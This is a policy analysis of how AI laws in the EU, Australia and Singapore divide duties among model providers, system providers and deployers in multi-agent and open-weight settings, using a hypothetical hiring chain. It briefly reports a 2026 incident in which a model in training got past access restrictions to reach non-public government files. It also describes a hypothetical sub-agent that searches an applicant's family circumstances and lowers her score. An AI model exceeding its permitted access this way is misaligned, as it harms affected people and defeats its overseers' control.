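# Who bears the duties in multi-agent AI systems and for open-source general-purpose models

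## The parties, the systems and the duties in question

Laws on artificial intelligence place duties on organisations. A company may have to test its system before selling it, keep records of what the system did, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, or put a person in a position to overrule the system. Policy papers call these duties guardrails, a word engineers also use for a filter in the software. Legislators drafted most of these rules for a simple arrangement in which one developer makes one system for one organisation to use.

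Two practices do not fit that arrangement. Companies increasingly connect AI agents from several suppliers, so a single decision can result from the work of many agents and firms. Some developers publish general-purpose models for anyone to download, alter and run, and then cannot control what happens to each copy. In both cases, somebody has to decide who must prevent harm and who pays if it occurs.

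### Models, agents and systems of agents

An AI model is the trained mathematical core of an AI product. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing software, and other firms can build it into their own products. By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EU's AI Act, it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

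*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes an AI agent as a model with two kinds of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and outside services. Together they run a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes what happened and plans again. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent.

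The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves the next action. Two firms can therefore build agents that behave quite differently on the same model, for example if one lets its agent send emails unprompted and the other requires approval first. This means that knowing who trained the model is little help in working out who decided what the agent may do.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. Often the agents pass work along a chain, and an orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, divides the task and hands out the parts. Two common protocols make this easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange messages and tasks.

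Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by how much common governance the agents have. In the simplest case, one organisation runs every agent and can inspect or change any of them. In the second, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, but none has access to the whole system. The third is the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. In the second and third cases, failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls apply.

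### Access through an interface and access to the weights

A developer can make a model available in two main ways. The first is as a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own computers and customers use by sending requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer then sees the traffic, can refuse a customer, and can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once.

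The other way to release a model is to publish its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of this open-weight model and change its behaviour by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning). The developer does not see what people do with their copies and cannot recall them. "Open source" is a narrower label for open-weight models whose licence and published information also meet a stated test of openness.

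The difference matters to legislators because a fault in a closed model can be repaired in one place. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in regulation. The committee treats the harms from open-weight models as a different kind of problem from frontier models outpacing risk management.

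### A hiring example

Suppose an employer buys a hiring assistant from Firm A. A's orchestrator receives the applications and sends each CV to a screening agent that Firm B runs. B built that agent on Lab L's open-weight model, which B fine-tuned on past hiring data. The orchestrator also queries Firm C's background-check agent, which runs on a closed model from Lab M.

| Party | Part in the example | Term for that part |
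|---|---|---|
| Employer | Uses the assistant to choose whom to interview | Deployer |
| Firm A | Sells the assistant and runs the orchestrator | System provider |
| Firm B | Fine-tunes L's model and supplies the screening agent | Modifier and system provider |
| Firm C | Supplies the background-check agent | System provider |
| Lab L | Published the open-weight model | Model provider |
| Lab M | Offers its closed model through an interface | Model provider |

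One well-qualified applicant took fourteen months out of work to care for a parent, and her last employer has since merged with another company and changed its name. B's specification requires the screening agent to mark any gap of more than a year for follow-up, so the agent marks hers. C's specification requires the background-check agent to report an employer as unconfirmed if it is not in the company register, and the old name is not there. A's orchestrator drops candidates with two open marks whenever enough others remain, so she is rejected without anyone at the hiring employer having read her CV.

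Every agent met its own specification. Three firms wrote those specifications separately, and the combination produced a rule that nobody wrote, under which a career break plus a merger means rejection. B and C each meant their mark as a prompt for a human to look again, but A's software counted the marks as points against her. Testing any one agent alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

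### Australia's proposal of 2024

The Australian government consulted the public on both problems, at least in part, in September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Organisations would have to set up an accountability process, manage risks, protect systems and govern data, test and monitor their systems, and make sure people can intervene. They would also have to tell people when AI is involved, let them contest the outcome, share information along the supply chain, keep records, and certify that they had complied.

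The plan covered hiring. The department classed an automated service that scans CVs to determine whether a person is suitable for a job as an example of a high-risk system, because it affects access to work and can discriminate against groups.

The department proposed dividing the guardrails between developers, who "design, build, train, adapt or combine" models and applications, and deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. Both terms are broader than those in the table above. On this wording, both labs and all three firms in the hiring example are developers. A, B and C are also deployers because they supply systems. The employer is the only party that is a deployer but not a developer. The department acknowledged that one organisation could hold both roles, and asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model before it counts as a developer. It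 also expected several organisations to share the guardrails for "a single AI system", but at least three systems in the hiring chain could fit that description.

The department wanted to assign duties by looking for the party best equipped to deal with each risk. It named two considerations: access to critical information, such as the training data, and the ability to intervene and change the system. With a closed model, the same firm has both, since Lab M knows how it trained its model and can change it at any time. With an open-weight model, they are split between parties. Lab L knows what went into the training but cannot change the copy that B has fine-tuned, while B can change its copy but may know very little about the original data.

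The department also proposed applying guardrails to all general-purpose models, regardless of their intended use. It reasoned that some of the risks are unforeseeable because these models can end up in settings their developers never designed them for. It asked whether a subset of the guardrails, or different ones, would suit these models better.

It made no proposal on open-source models. It observed that a deployer can adapt a published model for its own purposes, whereas a developer keeps control of a model it offers through an interface. It asked how the law should define open source so that firms cannot evade regulation by "open-washing", or calling a model open when it is not, and what duties should fall on those who develop and deploy models that really are open.

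### What became of the proposal

The government dropped the proposal before answering, and its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relied on existing law instead. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, calls the country's legal frameworks "robust" and does not mention the ten guardrails. Sector regulators stay in charge of AI harms in their own fields, and the government is setting up an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise the regulators. Fifteen months earlier, the same department had reported from its consultations that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

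The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this a major reversal. According to a July 2026 commentary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the government abandoned two and a half years of consultation "with almost no explanation".

Australian policy changed again within months. On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a speech at the University of Sydney. According to *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, the speech made access to the Australian market conditional and created an Office of AI in his department. *Australian AI Update*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes a planned set of mandatory Australian AI Standards, with legislation expected early in 2027. Many of the commitments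 it lists concern copyright and data centres. A third firm, Lander & Rogers, judged that AI regulation had returned in a more targeted form than the 2024 guardrails.

The most specific plan so far followed a security incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training got past access restrictions on a government health-statistics portal and reached non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) recounts, it wrote to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and a set of duties for frontier AI companies, meaning developers of the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists six. The companies would have to:

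- keep security controls in place through development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- follow updated standards as the technology changes

The government gave no date for a bill. A parliamentary committee's final report later that month also recommended an AI safety regulator, among more than 40 proposals. None of them is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

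The November plan is much narrower than the 2024 plan. In the hiring example, it would bind Lab M or Lab L if that lab's model is among the most advanced. It would impose no duties on A, B, C or the employer, the four parties whose choices produced the rejection. The six duties, as announced, do not distinguish between open-weight and closed models, so the department's 2024 questions about open source remain unanswered in Australian law.

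### The two layers of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one group of duties for general-purpose models and another for AI systems. A company that provides a model and a system can have both sets of duties.

The duties at the model layer apply to the provider of a general-purpose model regardless of what its customers do with it. The provider must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from some of these duties. Providers have further duties, including evaluation and incident reporting, for models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm that comes with the highest capabilities. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

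Duties at the system layer depend on what the system is for. The Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and requires only transparency for some others, such as chatbots. It leaves the rest unregulated, which the European Commission estimated when drafting the Act would be 85% of systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its data, make it record logs, provide for human oversight, register it in an EU database and supply instructions for use. A system supplied for hiring can therefore be high-risk, but Lab L's model does not become high-risk merely because somebody could use it for hiring.

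These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the delayed uses. The dates below come from the Commission and from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

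| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties for systems; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
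| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

If the rejected applicant lived in the EU and applied in December 2026, the two labs would already have duties under the Act, or would have them by August 2027 if their models are older. The high-risk duties for hiring systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, would not apply to anyone in the chain for another year. Until then she would have to rely on older law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a 2024 discussion of that rule, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave online recruitment without human intervention as an example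 of such an effect.

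## Which party in a chain of agents carries which duty

The employer, Firms A, B and C, and the two labs all had some part in the applicant's rejection. A legislator can divide the duties among them by legal role, by control over the risk, or by what each party can see. These methods tend to produce the same division when there is one developer and one customer, but often produce different ones in a chain of agents.

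### Role, control and visibility

The EU AI Act assigns duties mainly by role. Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name is the provider and carries most of the duties. Fabiano (2025) points out in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* that a firm cannot escape these duties by paying someone else to write the code. Roles are fairly easy to establish because the provider's name is on the product, but the name is weak evidence of who can repair a fault. If a recruitment agency sold another company's assistant under its own brand, the agency would count as the provider even if it had never seen the software.

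Australia's 2024 proposal used a "best equipped" test that assigned duties according to control. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected the developer of a general-purpose model to address the risks of every foreseeable use by its clients, while each client would assess only its own use. The department reasoned that a deployer may lack the insight or resources to judge how someone else trained a model.

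A third proposal comes from Maartje Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian research institute Mila who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft. Nugteren argues in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that responsibility should be "distributed according to visibility". Model providers would document what they know about how their models behave with other agents, and say where they have not tested this. System providers and deployers would bear the main responsibility for testing in the setting where the agents work, because they can see that setting.

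Staes-Polet's *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank The Future Society, places more of the duty on the labs. It also divides duties by expertise, resources and information, but assigns a particular responsibility to model providers because they have the most money and technical skill. That argument is persuasive for flaws in the model itself, but less so for the rejected applicant, because Lab M cannot know that A's software counts C's mark against her.

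If duties depended only on control or visibility, a firm could limit its duties by deliberately reducing either one. Under a pure visibility rule, for example, a company that kept no logs would owe very little because it would see very little. The law therefore needs some minimum duties that apply regardless of what a party chose to see or control, and legal roles are a practical way to assign them.

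### The argument from control

The case for assigning duties by control has four premises:

1. A duty to prevent harm is useful only if the party that carries it can act on it.
2. To act on it, the party needs information about the risk and the power to change the system.
3. For each risk, one party has more of both than anyone else.
4. The law can identify that party in advance.

If all four are true, the law should give the duty for each risk to the party that controls it.

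The first premise is mostly right, but control is negotiable. A customer can demand logs or a veto before it signs a contract, or decline to buy. An employer with no control over a hiring assistant may have accepted that when it bought the product. The second premise also holds, although information and power can belong to different parties, as with Lab L and Firm B.

The third premise fails in the hiring example. Any of four parties could have prevented the rejection on its own. B could have stopped marking career breaks, C could have searched for former company names, A could have changed the rule that two marks mean rejection, and the employer could have had somebody read the CVs that the assistant dropped. Each can also blame another party and be partly right. B and C can say that A misused their marks, A can say that it relied on what B and C sent, and the employer can say that it bought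 a finished product. A rule that depends on identifying the single party in control would leave the six parties with a lot to dispute.

One reply is to give any remaining duty to the party that combines the agents. In the example this is A, which chose B and C, receives both marks, and wrote the rule that adds them up. No other party could see all the parts. This also answers much of the fourth premise, since it is usually easier to find out who connected the agents than to measure how much control each party had.

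There are reasonable objections to giving the combiner the remaining duty. A may be a small company that buys from much larger ones and cannot inspect their agents, in which case it needs a right to information from them. B and C might also take less care if they expect A to answer for everything, so A's duty would have to be in addition to theirs. The combiner is not always a software company. If the employer had bought the two agents separately and connected them itself, the employer would bear the remaining duty. Where agents from different firms interact on the open internet, there may be no combiner, and then this solution does not work.

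### What the EU requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, so the same rules apply. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary".

Both layers of the Act apply to an agent built on another company's model, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains. Lab L and Firm B therefore each have their own duties. The paper classifies agents that screen CVs as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

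This makes A and B providers of high-risk systems. C's agent is probably on the high-risk list too if C sells it for vetting job candidates, but it may not be if C sells it as a general service for looking up companies. Nugteren warns that agents of the general kind can influence a high-risk decision from upstream, although nobody has to assess their combined effect. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would narrow this gap by treating some linked agents as one system.

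Articles 9 to 17 set out the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, from risk management to logging and human oversight. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes several of them. Risk management under Article 9 must cover foreseeable misuse. Article 10 requires representative training and test data, which the provider must check for bias. Article 13 covers the information that deployers receive, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system, meaning written procedures for meeting all these duties.

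Article 9 matters most for the rejected applicant. According to Schnurr, a provider has to assess how the parts it buys affect the risks of its own system. A's duty therefore covers what its assistant does with the marks from B and C. Where the combiner sells the combined system under its own name, the EU's role-based rule leads to much the same outcome as the argument for making the combiner responsible.

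Under Article 9, A must look for risks of this kind that are reasonably foreseeable. Nugteren notes that no provider can test its agent with every possible partner, but that interaction risks become harder to call unforeseeable as multi-agent deployments become normal. A could hardly call this risk unforeseeable, since it picked both partners and wrote the rule. B has a better case if it sells the same agent to many customers and cannot know what each will do with a mark. B could still have written in its Article 13 instructions that the mark means a human check is needed and does not count against the candidate.

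The employer, as the deployer, has much lighter duties under Article 26. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor how the system works, report problems to the provider and keep the logs it controls. This employer is most at risk of breaching the oversight duty, because nobody there read the applicant's CV.

The deployer's other duties depend heavily on what A, the provider, has told it. Nugteren finds that the Act gives deployers no framework for specifying, before they buy, how an agent should coordinate with other systems or what it should log. A deployer also cannot check this behaviour if the provider never had to document it. For example, an employer that faithfully follows poor instructions could still turn away good candidates.

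### When another party becomes the provider

Roles can change after a system is on the market. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three events that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else into the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
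2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The recruitment agency that sells A's assistant under its own brand is an example of the first event. An employer that retrained the assistant on its own past hires might bring about the second. The third is probably the easiest to trigger by accident. For example, a manager at an employer that never bought A's product might ask a general office assistant to rank job applicants. Schnurr thinks that using a general-purpose system for a high-risk task would likely count as changing its purpose. Under Article 25, the employer would then owe risk management, technical documentation and the other duties of a provider.

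After any of these events, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. The 2026 amendment specified that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

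It is reasonable to exempt a vendor from supporting a use it has forbidden, but a vendor can get this exemption with one clear sentence in its terms. The manager's employer would then have every duty of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them, which is nearly the opposite of the outcome the control argument supports.

"Substantial modification" also fits agents poorly. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects compliance. Nugteren objects that this definition presupposes separate events, whereas some agents adjust continuously through memory or long tasks. If A's orchestrator gradually learned to imitate the employer's choices, it would be hard to say when it changed or which party changed it.

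Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On that view, A should not sell such an agent, so who modified it matters less.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) is meant to get A the information it lacks. It covers any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, which must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

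Schnurr sets out what such agreements might contain. For risk management, suppliers could state their product's intended purpose, the risks they have found and the tests they have run. For record-keeping, they could say whether they keep their own logs and share them when the provider suspects a problem. Log sharing matters because A has to retain only the logs under its control, and C's agent runs on C's side of the connection.

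An agreement like this might have protected the applicant. If C had told A in writing that "unconfirmed" means only that a name is missing from the register, and that a person should follow it up, A would have had a good reason not to count the label against her.

It is less clear who has to sign. Read literally, Article 25(4) calls for a separate agreement between A and each supplier, possibly including Lab M. But A has no dealings with M and may not know which model C uses. Schnurr discusses a similar case, a multi-agent system that analyses job applications, and finds that the provider may be unable to identify every supplier and sign an agreement with each.

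Schnurr proposes following the existing contracts. A would sign agreements with B and C, who would obtain what they need from the labs. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) contains almost nothing about what suppliers further up the chain owe one another. Lab L's position is even odder, because B may have downloaded L's model without ever contacting the lab.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they had accepted such a use. Large software suppliers would benefit from this narrow reading, and the CERRE series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The practical point still holds, because A cannot sign a contract with a company it cannot identify.

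In December 2025, the Commission said it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, as reported in MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a list of the planned documents, also includes guidelines on substantial modification.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 and adopted its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July. It does not appear to have published the guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification, which are part of the same programme. Article 25(4) allows the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms but does not require it to.

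Technical standards are late as well. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Companies that comply with a harmonised standard can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Most of Articles 9 to 15 have no such standard yet, so A and B still have to work out for themselves what is enough.

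### Singapore's framework

Singapore starts at the other end of the chain. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework for agents at Davos in January 2026, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is guidance for organisations, not legislation. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies.

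IMDA divides the chain more finely than the EU does, into model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers and end users. It notes that one organisation can have several of these roles. Its basic rule is that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It does not list duties for each role.

Within the deploying organisation, IMDA suggests that leaders set the permitted uses and limits, product teams build and test the agents, security teams set the baseline protections, and users report faults. The deployer should use contracts with outside firms to clarify each party's obligations, and should ask for features such as access logs and a separate identity for each agent. If it cannot get these features, it should consider another supplier, build the agent itself or narrow the task.

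By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, keeps agents that come with outside software inside that software's own environment. MSD reasons that each vendor has tested its agent there but may not have tested it thoroughly across platforms.

Under this approach, the employer would answer for the applicant's rejection. IMDA also recommends human approval before final decisions in high-risk fields, which would probably have meant that a person saw her CV. Holding the employer responsible has considerable merit because it is the only party the applicant can find, and it can always choose not to use the assistant.

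The drawback is that the employer knows least about how the assistant works, and a small business has little power to make A hand over its logs. The EU imposes duties on A, so the employer does not have to negotiate for them. Singapore's guidance gives the employer good questions to ask but relies on market pressure to get A to answer them.

### Agents created at run time

So far, a person at some company has decided what each agent is for, but some orchestrators can create new agents while they work. Suppose A's orchestrator receives C's "unconfirmed" mark, starts a sub-agent and tells it to find out more about the candidate. The sub-agent searches the web, finds an old post about her father's illness and reports that she may have continuing care responsibilities. The orchestrator lowers her score, and the sub-agent shuts down.

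This fits the AI Act poorly because much of the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends and describes in its documents. Nobody at A intended or documented a search of the applicant's family life. If the sub-agent counted as a separate system, it would be hard to say what its intended purpose was or who had put it on the market.

It makes more sense to treat the sub-agent as part of A's assistant. It ran in A's software because of a feature A built, and its only task was to help choose candidates. It should therefore take on the assistant's purpose, and A should have a provider's duties for it. Otherwise, a provider could shed its duties by having software write the instructions.

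This becomes harder to maintain when the sub-agent goes outside A's software, for example by using another company's research agent that it has just found. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible for connections that exist only while a system is running, and notes that the outside service's provider may not know the service has become part of a high-risk system. A would still have its own duties, but Article 25(4) would be of little help to it.

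IMDA observes that current authentication systems generally assume one individual user and work poorly when agents "spin up multiple sub-agents". For now, it recommends giving each agent a unique, verifiable identity, recording whom it acts for, and keeping all identities in a central register. Permissions should be narrow, limited in time and not transferable. As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent more access than that person has.

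IMDA would allow an agent's identity to be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If sub-agents create their own sub-agents, this could produce a long chain of agents with no person on record. The register would need to link each chain to somebody who can answer for it.

Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's basic task is to list all of its agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A cannot list sub-agents that do not exist yet, but it can list what any sub-agent may do and have the software block everything else. If that list had allowed only the company register and the applicant's own documents, the search for her family circumstances would have failed, whatever the orchestrator had instructed. For agents created at run time, written limits on action may be a better basis for A's duties than a written purpose.

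### The duties in the hiring example

Agents may increase some of the labs' duties. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers whether to designate the model as having systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a lab with such models to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Nothing as specific exists yet for dividing responsibility between A, B and C.

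The table assumes that the postponed high-risk duties for hiring already apply.

| Party | Main duties under the EU AI Act | What it could have done for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Follow A's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor it, report problems and keep the logs it controls. It takes on a provider's duties if it rebrands the assistant, substantially modifies it or turns another system to hiring. | Have someone read the CVs that the assistant drops |
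| Firm A | Articles 9 to 17 for the whole assistant, including its sub-agents and the way it combines marks; written agreements with B and C | Test career breaks and company mergers together, and stop counting marks as points |
| Firm B | Articles 9 to 17 for the screening agent, including the data used for fine-tuning; information and help for A | State that a mark calls for a human check |
| Firm C | Information and help for A under a written agreement; also Articles 9 to 17 if its agent is itself high-risk | State what "unconfirmed" means, and search former company names |
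| Lab L | Duties for its general-purpose model, reduced if the release qualifies as open source; further duties if the model has systemic risk | Almost nothing, as it does not control B's copy |
| Lab M | Duties for its general-purpose model, including information for C; further duties if the model has systemic risk | Very little, as it cannot see how A uses C's result |

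## When several agents count as one system

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to an AI system, but the Act has no clear rule on where one system ends and the next begins. The hiring assistant could be one system or three. If it is three, C can argue that its agent only looks up names in a register, and A can argue that its orchestrator only counts marks, so the high-risk duties might apply only to B's agent. If it is one, some company has to bear the duties for the whole system, including agents it does not run and cannot inspect.

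The appliedAI Institute, which trains companies to comply with the Act, describes the same difficulty in a personnel platform. One vendor supplies the CV screening tool and another supplies the tool that analyses video interviews. The employer has added its own assistant for writing interview notes, and a third vendor's dashboard summarises candidate feedback. The institute classes only the first two tools as high-risk when it assesses each tool separately.

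The institute warns that a company drawing the boundary too widely may apply strict rules to parts that do not need them, or take on a provider's duties for tools it merely uses. If the boundary is too narrow, the company may overlook high-risk parts. The institute advises companies to document and justify the boundary they choose. This leaves the first decision to firms that often save money by drawing the boundary narrowly.

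### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A narrow boundary is attractive because Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose is on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain the four conditions. A system needs to meet only one of them. It must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
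- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that comes later

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons and register the system in the EU database, but it has none of the other high-risk duties. Systems that profile people never qualify. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

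### The Commission's rule for combined systems

The draft would stop companies from splitting a high-risk product into parts to use this exemption. If several AI systems form part of a larger one, and their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", the European Commission would classify the combination as a single system, which is high-risk if it is meant for a listed use. A part cannot rely on its own exemption if the whole influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agents that interact through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

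A part can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed anything into the decision that materially influences it.

In a later passage of the draft, the Commission denies the exemption to any system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Taken literally, this would remove the exemption from an agent with a minor task in recruitment just because it is connected to other agents. The passage is probably loosely worded, since it refers back to a paragraph on an unrelated subject.

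The wording of the draft guidelines could still change. The European Commission's summary page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. The compliance firm Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

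The guidelines will not be binding even then, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy still expects national regulators to use them as a starting point, and advises any company that classifies its system differently to keep a record of its reasons.

### One firm runs every agent

If A had built all three agents itself, the rule would prevent it from escaping the high-risk duties by presenting its assistant as a separate CV reader, register search and counting program. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks the draft "effectively closes potential avenues for fragmentation", and that seems right for a single firm.

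The rule also covers parts that look trivial. The European Commission treats software as exempt if it organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. If A used the same software to feed its screening agent, the software would probably lose the exemption. That would be justified, because an agent that misreads a date could record a career break that never happened, and the screening agent would then mark it.

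A's tool for sending acknowledgement emails would stay exempt because it has no effect on who gets an interview. The extra work for A is modest because A can inspect every part and has to test the whole assistant anyway.

### Three firms with one purpose

In the original example, the agents belong to three companies, but A connected them to choose whom to interview, and their marks together determine the outcome. Under the draft, the assistant is therefore one high-risk system, even though no company runs all of it.

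B's agent would be high-risk even without this rule. It screens CVs using what it learned from past hiring decisions, and the draft treats any analysis that may restrict an applicant's access to a job as a listed use. This differs from software that flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them, which the Commission would exempt.

The rule makes more difference to C. Two of the Commission's examples resemble C's agent, and they have opposite results:

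- A background-check system gathers an applicant's work history, finances and online activity, and produces risk scores or alerts, for example about unexplained employment gaps. The Commission classes it as high-risk.
- Another system checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register. It reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem. The Commission would exempt it as a narrow procedural task.

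C's agent is much closer to the second example. If C sold it separately for vetting candidates, it would be on the list but probably exempt. As part of A's assistant, it would lose the exemption because its mark counts towards a rejection.

This is the right result for the applicant because A's software removed the person who handles the problem cases in the Commission's example of an exempt system.

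It is harder to justify to C. BSA, a software industry trade group, objects to this part of the draft in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), arguing that the maker of a low-risk system could acquire high-risk duties because of another company's decision, which the maker neither controls nor sees. The timing supports this complaint, because C has to assess its agent before putting it on the market, and A might connect it to a hiring assistant a year later.

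C could try to protect itself by forbidding the use of its agent in hiring, but under the draft, this would take more than adding a sentence to the terms of service. The European Commission would disregard the exclusion if the provider's marketing or examples promoted the forbidden use. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable.

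The draft requires a provider to describe its limits clearly and consistently in all its materials, which C could do. BSA overstates this requirement in arguing that the Commission should remove the wording about foreseeable uses because no provider can technically prevent them all.

### Agents with no common purpose

Suppose another employer offers the applicant an interview and she asks her personal agent to book it. The employer's scheduling agent publishes a few free slots. Before accepting one, her agent asks a rail company's agent about trains, which slows its replies to anyone who sends many queries. By the time the reply arrives, another candidate's agent has taken the slot. Her agent tries the next slot, sends more queries and waits longer for each reply, until no slots are left.

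She has lost a chance at a job, but nobody set up these agents to select candidates. The Commission would exempt interview scheduling as a narrow procedural task, and in its examples, job-search tools that only the candidate controls are not on the high-risk list. The rail company's agent has nothing to do with recruitment. The agents' actions are linked, but the agents serve no common high-risk purpose, so the rule does not count them as one system.

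Nugteren welcomes the draft's approach to split systems but points out that the rule covers only agents that jointly serve one high-risk purpose. It does not cover the collective risks that arise when agents under separate control interact.

Extending the rule to cover these agents would achieve little. The "system" would include a railway's software and the phones of every other candidate, a combination that no company put on the market or could test. Nugteren accepts that some risks of this kind belong under other laws, such as competition law when agents collude.

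### Who is the provider of the combined system

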